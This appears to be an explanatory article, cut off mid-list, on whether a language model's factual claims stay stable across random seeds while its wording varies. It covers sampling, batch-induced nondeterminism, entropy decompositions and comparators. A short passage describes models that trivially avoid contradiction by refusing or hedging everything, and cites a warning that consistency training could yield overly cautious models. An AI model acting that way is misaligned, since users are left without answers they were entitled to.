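# Keeping a language model's claims stable across random seeds while its wording varies

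## Why the same prompt gives different answers

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt tend to produce different texts. This is fine for a poem, but for a question of fact it matters whether the answers differ only in wording or also in what they claim. *Claim stability* is the property that answers from different random draws make the same claims, however much their wording varies. Anyone who looks up a drug dose with a language model depends on this property, and usually asks only once.

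Suppose someone asks a model three times when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize and gets these answers: "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911," "It was in 1911 that Curie received her second Nobel Prize," and "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910." The first two differ only in wording. The third contradicts them and is wrong (the correct year is 1911), although it differs from the first by only one character. All three can come from one model with unchanged settings, and the same mechanism produces both the harmless change in wording and the harmful change in date.

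### How a model draws its words

The pieces are *tokens*: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes the whole text so far, prompt included, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first token has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles every score before the exponential, which raises the first token's probability.

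| Token | Score | Probability at T = 2 | At T = 1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The odds of A over B are 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and they grow without limit as the temperature approaches zero. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead always takes the token with the highest score, a method called *greedy decoding*.

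At any other temperature, the software draws the next token at random. In the simplest version, it lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, token A covers 0 to 0.67, B covers 0.67 to 0.91, and C covers the rest. If a random number generator then produces 0.70, the model writes B, because 0.70 falls in B's range. At temperature 0.5, the same number would fall in A's range.

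The software then appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure with new scores that depend on the token just drawn, so an early draw can strongly affect the rest of the answer. Once the answer contains "1910", a following sentence that fits 1910 becomes more probable. A draw that changes only the wording can also shift the odds of a later fact, such as a date, because the scores for the date depend on every word before it.

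A model is unlikely to repeat a long answer exactly, even if it strongly favors one token at each step. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Most departures from the most likely token may well be changes in wording. A model's *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities of all the complete answers it could give to one prompt under fixed settings, and a single answer is one draw from it.

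### What a seed fixes

Computers usually get random numbers from a formula that turns a starting number into a long, random-looking sequence. In text generation, the starting number is called the *sampling seed*. If the seed, prompt, settings and exact arithmetic are the same, the formula produces the same sequence and the model writes the same text.

A *training seed*, unlike a sampling seed, fixes the randomness while developers train a model, such as the initial values of some of its weights and the order of the examples. Changing it yields a different model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large further on 13 standard tasks, five times each, changing only this seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the five models averaged 85% accuracy with a spread of about a quarter of a point, but any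 two of them disagreed, on average, on about 5% of the questions. None of that disagreement comes from sampling, because RoBERTa-large acts as a classifier here and draws no tokens. From here on, "across random seeds" means across sampling seeds.

People who want consistent answers often fix the seed, but this only repeats one draw. Suppose the answer distribution in the Curie case puts 90% on 1911 and 10% on 1910. A user who fixes the seed at 42 and gets 1911 will get 1911 a hundred times in a row, even though one seed in ten would have given 1910. Those hundred answers count as one observation. A fixed seed is useful for replaying a bug or comparing two versions of a program, but it doesn't change the distribution that other users draw from.

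Not every provider guarantees that reusing a seed will reproduce the same output. According to the blogger zansara, OpenAI describes its seed parameter as best effort and warns that changes on its side can alter the output.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. The variation comes from the arithmetic used to compute the model's outputs.

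Computers store a language model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each of the model's scores is computed from long chains of such sums. Rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, but that is enough to swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied.

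Many engineers blamed parallel hardware for changes in the order of addition between runs. A graphics chip (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once, and the parts might finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the order to how the chip schedules its threads. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, writes that he had believed something similar "like many others".

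He's post makes a good case against this. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got identical bits every time. But one row of the product came out differently when he computed it alone than when he computed it in a batch of 2,048 rows. Servers also use batches, processing many users' requests together for speed. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up the work differently for different batch sizes. So the rounding in one user's answer depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

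An independent measurement supports this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched exactly. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two highest scores differed by less than 0.05.

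Even a rate of 0.19% per token matters in a long answer, because the answer contains many tokens and one change can redirect everything after it. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question whose answers diverged at a single word. In one run, "know" was more likely than "have", at 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Number format has a large effect. Most servers store numbers in 16 bits, often in BF16 format, which keeps only 7 bits for the fraction, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in the 32-bit FP32. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their test in all three formats on one type of chip, batching changed 320 tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) tested six models and found that switching between the two 16-bit formats changes the greedy output for 49% to 100%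 of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

Rounding error can change a model's final answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

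A quick check can miss the effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave exactly the same output as the prompt run alone, but the batch of eight diverged at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores shifted at about 55% of steps with 256-token sequences but at none with 512-token sequences, so a test using only the longer sequences would have missed the problem.

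### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The best-known demonstration is also in Thinking Machines Lab's post. The lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

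He then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical.

The experiment counted 80 distinct strings, and nobody reports having compared the claims in them, so the count doesn't show that the model gave 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. At the first split, the two versions are compatible, because Queens is part of New York City and one version is just more specific. The experiment shows that greedy decoding on a shared server does not fix the text, but it doesn't show how often the facts changed.

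Batch-invariant kernels are slower. On one GPU, 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. On a shared server, these kernels can slow down everyone's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable output, but the whole batch had to run on the slower kernels and total throughput dropped by 56%.

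More recent engineering has made deterministic inference faster. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep most of the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings of the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, while the programs' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Xin, Feng and colleagues also found that SGLang's deterministic mode, with temperature sampling and a fixed seed, changed its outputs in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used a different sampling rule.

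Even perfect batch-invariant kernels only make a run repeatable. If a model's two leading candidates for a date are almost tied, the model will return the same one every time, and the output won't show that the other was nearly as likely.

### Identical text and identical answers

In an early study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured changes in the facts separately from changes in the text. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to five then-current models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and ran every question ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They calculated TARr@10, the share of questions on which all ten texts match character for character, and TARa@10, the share on which all ten runs choose the same option. Under TARa@10, "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as equal.

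A model's answers can stay almost constant across runs while its wording varies. On a task about putting three objects in order, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but wrote the same text in all ten for only 36.8%. On a task about humorous edits of film and band names, it chose the same option every time for 95.2% of the questions and wrote the same text every time for none.

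Answers can also change from run to run. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the questions. Counting its best run on each question would have given it a score of 88%, and counting its worst would have given it 44%. Longer outputs were associated with less agreement on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that the program that extracted the chosen options had many hand-written rules, so some of the disagreement may come from the program rather than the models.

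In 2024, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because they reached the models through services run by others. They suspected the optimisations that such services use, and the variation disappeared when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without any optimisations. That result fits the batching explanation published a year later. The title of the published version, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), restricts the finding to hosted models.

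In later work, newer models also changed their text more often than their final answers. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) at three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. With standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

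| Study | Model | Task | Runs | Same text every time | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ordering three objects | 10 | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o | Humorous name edits | 10 | 0% | 95.2% |
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o | College mathematics | 10 | 0% | 50.0% |
| Atil and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | College mathematics | 10 | 0% | 25.0% |
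| Xin and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | School mathematics | 3 | 40.1% | 97.5% |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | School mathematics | 3 | 63.3% | 98.8% |

The last two rows do not show that models have become more stable since 2024, because three runs offer fewer chances for disagreement than ten, and both models solve about 94% of the GSM8K problems, which leaves few questions on which their answers might vary. These figures also describe only the variation at temperature zero. Ordinary sampling adds more, and separate tests are needed to measure how stable current models' answers are under it.

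### Models without a temperature setting

Users cannot choose greedy decoding for many newer models. Reasoning models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, often accept only the default temperature. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error a user received after requesting 0.1: "Only the default (1) value is supported." A user's table in another thread on the forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows the same restriction for OpenAI's reasoning models generally, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off.

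Some of Anthropic's models have similar limits, according to the documentation of two companies that pass requests on to them. LiteLLM reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top_p (a setting that restricts the draw to the most probable tokens). OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists both settings as unsupported for Claude 5 Sonnet and adds that the service will ignore them. Someone who sets the temperature to zero there gets no error message and may well believe that the randomness is off.

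## What it means for claims to be stable while wording varies

Many users can't turn off a model's randomness, so a requirement for consistent answers has to limit what the randomness may change. To define claim stability exactly, we need a rule for extracting claims from a text and a limit on how much the claims may disagree between seeds.

### From texts to claims

Call the prompt x and the model's answer Y. A map g takes both and returns the set of claims the answer makes:

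M = g(x, Y)

In the Curie example, g returns "second Nobel Prize in 1911" for the first two answers and "second Nobel Prize in 1910" for the third. The map needs the prompt because a short answer such as "1911" expresses a claim only when combined with the question.

Researchers have used different rules to decide whether two answers make the same claim. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. As answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a *collapsing function*, which assigns each pair of prompt and answer to one of a finite number of classes. In practice, they have a strong language model extract a short answer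 from the text. This discards more detail than mutual entailment does. An answer that also gives the population of Paris is still in the class "Paris", but mutual entailment puts it in a separate group because "Paris" doesn't entail the population.

The probability that a model makes a given set of claims is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that make them:

P(M = m) = Σ P(Y = y), over all texts y with g(x, y) = m

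This sum covers far too many texts to compute directly. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to draw independent answers and sort them into classes.

Some answers will fit no class. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) keeps a separate place for them in its version of the map. If 60% of a model's answers recommend urgent treatment and the other 40% fit no class, dropping the 40% would make the model look perfectly stable.

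### Three grades and a tolerance

Let M and M′ be the claims of two answers to the same prompt, drawn with independently chosen seeds. In its strictest form, the requirement is that M = M′ for every pair of seeds. One odd seed in a million would break that, so a usable version includes a tolerance ε:

P(M = M′) ≥ 1 − ε

The *disagreement rate* is the probability that two runs make different claims, and it must be at most the tolerance ε. If a model answers 1911 on 90% of runs and 1910 on 10%, two runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The disagreement rate is therefore 18%, which is too high if ε is 5%.

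Equality is the strictest of three relations one could require between the two answers:

- *Identical claims*: each answer makes every claim the other makes, and no others.
- *No contradictions*: nothing in one answer is incompatible with anything in the other.
- *Same answer*: both give the same reply to the question asked, whatever else they add.

Two responses that make identical claims give the same answer, and they don't contradict each other unless those claims are themselves contradictory. But responses can give the same answer and still contradict each other. If the question is when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, "1911, for chemistry" and "1911, for physics" agree on the year but not the field. Responses can also be compatible when only one of them answers the question. "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" doesn't contradict "Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911", but it doesn't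 give the year. For looking up facts, it seems sensible to require both the same answer and no contradictions, which still lets the model add or drop background detail.

Answers can't always be sorted into groups by whether they contradict each other. "In the early 1910s" is compatible with both "in 1910" and "in 1911", but those two contradict each other. A test for contradictions therefore has to compare answers in pairs.

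The tolerance could instead apply to the model's most common set of claims. If that set has probability p, two answers agree with probability between p² and p. A disagreement rate of 5% or less therefore means that set appears on at least 95% of runs. But if it appears on 95% of runs, the disagreement rate could be as high as 9.75%.

It also matters whether the tolerance applies to each prompt or to an average across prompts. Suppose a model is perfectly stable on 98 of 100 questions and picks between two answers with equal probability on the other two. Its average disagreement rate is only 1%, but its rate on each of those two questions is 50%.

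### Splitting the randomness in two

The requirement can also be written in terms of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. Here, H(Y) is the entropy of the model's answer distribution. A single answer can't reveal it. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with two possible first words, each with a probability of 0.49. Each word opens its own tree of continuations, and one answer follows a path through only one of them.

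The joint entropy of text and claims can be expanded in two ways:

H(Y, M) = H(Y) + H(M | Y)

H(Y, M) = H(M) + H(Y | M)

The vertical bar means "given". The text determines the claims, so nothing about M remains uncertain once Y is known, and H(M | Y) = 0. Setting the two lines equal gives

H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y | M)

The total randomness of a model's output is the randomness of its claims, H(M), plus the randomness of its wording once the claims are fixed, H(Y | M). Claim stability requires H(M) to be small, but H(Y | M) can be any size. Kuhn and colleagues call H(M) *semantic entropy* and estimate it from samples.

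Suppose a model makes one claim with probability 0.9 and an incompatible one with probability 0.1, and has eight equally likely phrasings for each. The entropy of the claim, H(M), is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The entropy of the wording given the claim, H(Y | M), is 3 bits. The table compares this model with three others.

| Model | Claims, H(M) | Wording, H(Y given M) | Total, H(Y) |
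|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims at 0.9 and 0.1, eight phrasings each | 0.47 | 3 | 3.47 |
| One claim, eight phrasings (the ideal) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One claim, one phrasing (deterministic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two claims at 0.5 each, one phrasing each | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last model is the least stable of the four, but its total entropy is a third of the ideal model's. Ranking models by how much their text varies would therefore wrongly rate it as more stable than the ideal model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) makes the same point about token-level uncertainty, which mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

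Kuhn and colleagues give an example with the same 0.9 to 0.1 split. A model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three texts and 0.33 over the two meanings. They use natural logarithms, so their 0.33 equals the same 0.47 bits.

The identity holds only if g is a fixed rule. If a judge model extracts the claims and samples its output at random, it can extract different claims from the same text. H(M | Y) is then above zero, and some of the measured instability comes from the judge.

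Entropy also ignores how much two claims differ. A model that alternates between 1911 and 1910 gets the same H(M) as one that alternates between 1911 and 1811, or between "1911" and "1911, for chemistry". H(M) therefore measures stability only at the grade where claims must be identical, and can't show whether answers contradict each other.

The split also depends on the choice of g, so a stability figure means little until someone has decided which differences in text count as differences in claims. If g put every distinct text in its own class, all the entropy would be in H(M), and if it put all answers in one class, H(M) would be zero for any model.

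### Where wording ends and claims begin

One workable rule is that two answers make different claims if the difference between them could lead someone who relies on the answer to a different belief or decision. This rule settles most cases, and the table gives one pair of answers for each kind of case that remains hard.

| Case | One run | Another run | Identical claims? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
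| Omitted fact | Ibuprofen helps with headaches. | Ibuprofen helps with headaches, but avoid it if you have a stomach ulcer. | No | Yes |
| Rounding | Everest is 8,849 m high. | Everest is about 8,800 m high. | No | Depends on the precision needed |
| Emphasis | The drug works well, though it can cause nausea. | The drug can cause nausea, though it works well. | Yes | Yes |
| Hedge | The bridge opened in 1932. | The bridge probably opened in 1932. | No | Yes, if only the year matters |
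| Implied recommendation | Repairing the laptop costs $300. | Repairing the laptop costs $300, and a new one costs $350. | No | No, if the question was whether to repair it |
| Refusal | The bridge opened in 1932. | I can't help with that. | No | No |

None of these pairs contains a contradiction, so a test that looked only for contradictions would pass all six.

If every omitted fact counted as a change in the model's claims, the model would have to choose the same details each time, which would remove much of the variation that people want to keep. But leaving out the ulcer warning could change what a reader does. A tester can list in advance the facts that an answer to each question must contain, and count only omissions of those facts.

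When answers round a number differently, the tester has to set a margin within which they count as the same claim, and the right margin depends on the use. "About 8,800 m" is precise enough for a quiz but not for a survey. The word "about" also matters, because "8,849 m" and "8,848 m" contradict each other if both are stated as exact, even though they differ by only a metre.

The two sentences about the drug make the same claims and differ only in emphasis, so they count as a change in wording. This is uncomfortable, because someone who reads one may well come away keener on the drug than someone who reads the other. If the question was whether to take the drug, a tester could count the overall verdict as a separate claim.

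Hedges such as "probably" lower a claim's stated confidence by varying degrees. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises methods that treat meanings as either the same or different, because they miss the gradations between "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures.

*Implied recommendations.* Read literally, the longer answer about the laptop only adds a price, but most people who asked whether to repair it would take the answer as advice to buy a new one. When the question asks for advice, g should include what the answer recommends, even if no sentence states it.

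A refusal makes no claim about the bridge, so it can't contradict one. A model that answers half the time and refuses half the time would pass a test for contradictions, even though some users get an answer and others don't. It's better to count refusal as one of M's possible values. Larsen (2025) does this for harmful requests in *The Instability of Safety*. He labels each response as refusing, partly complying or complying, and counts a change of label as a change of decision, while the text may vary freely under each label.

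The no-contradictions grade is so lenient that a model that always refused would count as perfectly stable, which also creates a problem for training. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models for consistency, but warn that this could produce overly cautious models that avoid contradiction trivially.

### Why stated confidence counts as a claim

Suppose a model gives A a probability of about 70% and B about 30%. It could answer "A" on 70% of runs and "B" on the rest, in which case H(M) would be 0.88 bits and two users would get different answers 42% of the time. Or it could answer "probably A, about 70%" on every run, in which case H(M) would be zero and every user would learn that the answer might be B. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, but its claim is stable only in the second.

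This works only if the confidence is part of M. If it counted as wording, "certainly A" and "possibly A" would count as the same claim, even though someone deciding whether to double-check a dose would treat them differently. Confidence also needs a margin, as other numbers do, because few people would act differently on 70% and 72%.

Hedged answers can also contradict each other. If A and B can't both be true, "probably A" and "probably B" are incompatible, because at most one can have a probability above one half. "Possibly A" and "possibly B" are compatible, so a model could avoid contradictions by hedging every claim with "possibly", just as it could by refusing to answer.

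The confidence a model states is different from how often it gives an answer. Dixon treats the number a model prints and the probability it assigns to a phrase as separate measurements, and assumes neither equals the other. A model could write "90% sure" on every run while alternating between answers A and B, and its claims would be unstable even though the number never changed. Repeating a confidence figure on every run also doesn't show that it is correct.

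### Questions without one settled answer

The requirement fits questions with one settled answer, such as a date or a legal deadline. For other questions it needs a different form.

Some questions have several valid answers. If a user asks for the name of a Nobel laureate in chemistry, the model can give different names on different runs, and forcing it to give the same one every time would make it worse. Stability here means that every name must be valid and that what the model says about each person must stay consistent across runs. For example, the model shouldn't name Curie on one run and deny on another that she won the prize.

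An ambiguous question may have one settled answer for each reading. "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?" could refer to her 1903 prize or her 1911 prize. A model that alternates between the bare years doesn't contradict itself, but its users can't tell which prize each answer is about. The stability requirement should apply to each reading separately, and the answer should make clear which reading it takes or cover both.

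Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, studied number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19, under the rule 4x + 3, or with 15, under a rule that uses a bitwise operation. They gave OpenAI models a list of the possible rules and asked for the next number and the rule in separate prompts, always at temperature zero. The number fit the rule 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimated that models with the same accuracy would have reached 9% to 15% by picking valid answers at random.

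Greedy decoding shows only one continuation, so the researchers also looked at the probabilities of the others, which they could do only for text-davinci-003. The model almost always ranked the other valid continuations above the wrong ones, which suggests that sampling could produce them too. But the test compared only ranks, and an alternative with a probability of 1% could pass it, so the result doesn't show how often sampling would replace 19 with 15.

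The models are long out of date, but the sequences still illustrate the problem well. A test that required the same next number on every run would count a switch between 15 and 19 as a failure, although both are valid. Bartsch and colleagues used a better measure, which requires the number to fit the rule the model gives.

For opinions, Pres and colleagues define consistency for each group of users. Users who have stated the same values should get answers that agree in substance, and when two groups' values conflict, each group should get an answer that fits its own values. If the user has not stated any values, a model could still give a stable account of the main arguments on each side.

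Fiction needs the least stability across seeds. The plot can change with each seed, because one story can't contradict another. Each story still needs to be consistent with itself and with any real facts the user asked to keep.

### Testing without an answer key

Testers of ordinary software normally compare a program's output with the correct output, but they often lack a *test oracle*, a way of telling whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998, posted online in 2020), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed running the program on several related inputs and checking the outputs against each other. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin x. If the program's values for the two sides differ by more than rounding error, it has a fault.

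*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a *metamorphic relation* as a relation among two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct. The definition assumes a function f that gives one output for each input. A language model fits if the seed counts as part of the input and the settings and arithmetic are held fixed, so that Y = f(x, s) for prompt x and seed s. Claim stability is then a metamorphic relation in which the outputs for (x, s) and (x, s′) must make the same claims. Pres and colleagues use a similar form, in which a relation between the prompts implies a relation between the answers, which can be equivalence, entailment or factual consistency. For claim stability, the prompts are identical.

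A tester can check this relation without knowing the correct answers. If one run gives 1911 and another gives 1910, at least one of them is wrong. But the relation is only a necessary condition for correctness, so a model that gives 1910 on every run satisfies it even if the correct year is 1911. If the tolerance is above zero, a single mismatch isn't a failure, so the tester has to estimate the mismatch rate from many pairs of runs.

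*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports results from about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations that mostly involve changing the prompt. A manual check of 937 reported violations found that only about 62% were real. Some of the false ones arose because the change had accidentally altered the prompt's meaning, and others because the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Terragni notes that the program that scores the outputs' similarity becomes part of the oracle. A test that changes only the seed avoids accidental changes to the prompt's meaning, but it can still report a violation when both answers are acceptable. Its results are therefore only as reliable as its *comparator*, the procedure that decides whether two answers make the same claims.

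### Changing the seed and changing the prompt

Much of the research on consistency asks whether a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. This is a different property. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, start from a measure that Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, the share of answer pairs that match exactly:

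consistency = (1 / n(n − 1)) × (number of ordered pairs i ≠ j with yᵢ = yⱼ)

One study replaces exact match with a score for similarity of meaning, and applies it to answers to paraphrases of a question and to answers to the same question at several temperatures. All eight models scored lower across paraphrases than across temperatures. The comparison across temperatures doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because each temperature has its own answer distribution.

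A model can be perfectly stable across seeds and still change its answer with the phrasing. A model under exact greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but it may give 1911 to one phrasing and 1910 to another. The reverse can't happen if stability means that separately sampled answers agree. Let pₘ be the probability of claims m under one phrasing and qₘ the probability under another. The two answers agree with probability

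Σ pₘqₘ ≤ √(Σ pₘ² × Σ qₘ²)

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sums on the right are the agreement rates across seeds for each phrasing, so agreement across phrasings can't exceed the geometric mean of the two.

Readers of published results can mistake disagreement caused by the seed for an effect of phrasing. Suppose a model answers 1911 with probability 0.9 and 1910 with probability 0.1, however the question is phrased. A test that draws one answer per phrasing will find disagreement in 18% of pairs, all of it caused by the seed. To separate the effects, a tester has to draw several answers for each phrasing and compare the disagreement between phrasings with the disagreement within each one.

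Stability under rephrasing can also mean that each claim keeps the same probability, even if the claim a model makes changes from seed to seed. In an example from Dixon, one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the patient's case is urgent, so that claim has a probability of 0.60 under both prompts. Suppose the other probabilities also stay fixed, at 0.25 for routine follow-up, 0.10 for insufficient information and 0.05 for a single other response. Rewording the prompt then doesn't change the probability of any claim, but two answers to the same prompt with different seeds would still disagree about 57% of the time.

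## Judging whether two short answers mean the same

Testers mainly compare short answers in four ways: exact match, embedding similarity, entailment in both directions, and a judge model. Each method makes different kinds of mistakes, and the table gives one correct and one wrong verdict for each.

| Comparator | A correct verdict | A wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "1911" and "1910" differ | "1911" and "In 1911" differ |
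| Embedding similarity | "The drug is safe" and "The medicine is harmless" match | "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" match |
| Entailment in both directions | "Paris" and "It's Paris" match | "1998" and "1 October 1998" differ, when the question needs only a year |
| Judge model | "1998" and "1 October 1998" match, when the question needs only a year | "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" match |

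The wrong verdict on the 1998 dates comes from a published experiment. The other wrong verdicts are illustrations of what can happen.

### Four comparators

Exact match counts two answers as the same only if their characters agree, usually after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. It works well for option letters and bare numbers. Nearly all its errors are pairs that it counts as different even though they mean the same, because identical answers to the same question make the same claims. The share of answer pairs that differ as strings is therefore an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

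An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The comparator scores how similar two lists are, and the tester chooses a cut-off above which two answers match. A crude version that only counts words can score a contradiction higher than a paraphrase. "The drug is safe" has four words and "The drug is not safe" has five, and they share four, so their cosine similarity is 4 / √(4 × 5), or 0.89. "The drug is safe" and "The medicine is harmless" share only two words and score 0.5. Trained embeddings recognise synonyms and should do much better on the second pair. But they still measure overall similarity, so they may give a high score to two answers that differ only by a "not" or a digit.

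An entailment model takes two texts in order and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. To test whether two answers entailed each other, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They compared its output with 300 hand-labelled examples each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage. It was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA examples and about 95% of the CoQA examples.

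The entailment model also needs the question, because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a claim without it. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before comparing the answers.

Mutual entailment separates an answer from a more specific version of it, even when the check includes the question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the samples they print give 1 October 1998 and one gives only 1998. Their method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although they think the difference probably didn't matter there. Separating the two answers is correct at the strictest grade of stability, because they don't make identical claims, but it is an error in a test for the same answer.

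A judge model is a general-purpose language model given the question, both answers and an instruction. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to label whether one answer entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. They chose it over DeBERTa for sentence-length answers, partly because its labels agreed well with human raters' labels. The tester can also specify in the prompt how closely the answers must match, for instance by telling the judge that only the year matters.

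A judge can miss a small difference that changes the claim. In Farquhar and colleagues' example of an unstable answer, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, on some runs and KRAS G12D on others. A judge that treated this difference as a typo would hide the instability that the test is meant to detect.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

With more than two answers, a tester needs to turn many verdicts into one figure. One option is to estimate the semantic entropy, H(M), by sorting the answers into groups:

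1. Draw several answers to the same prompt with different seeds.
2. Let the first answer start a group. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group until one matches.
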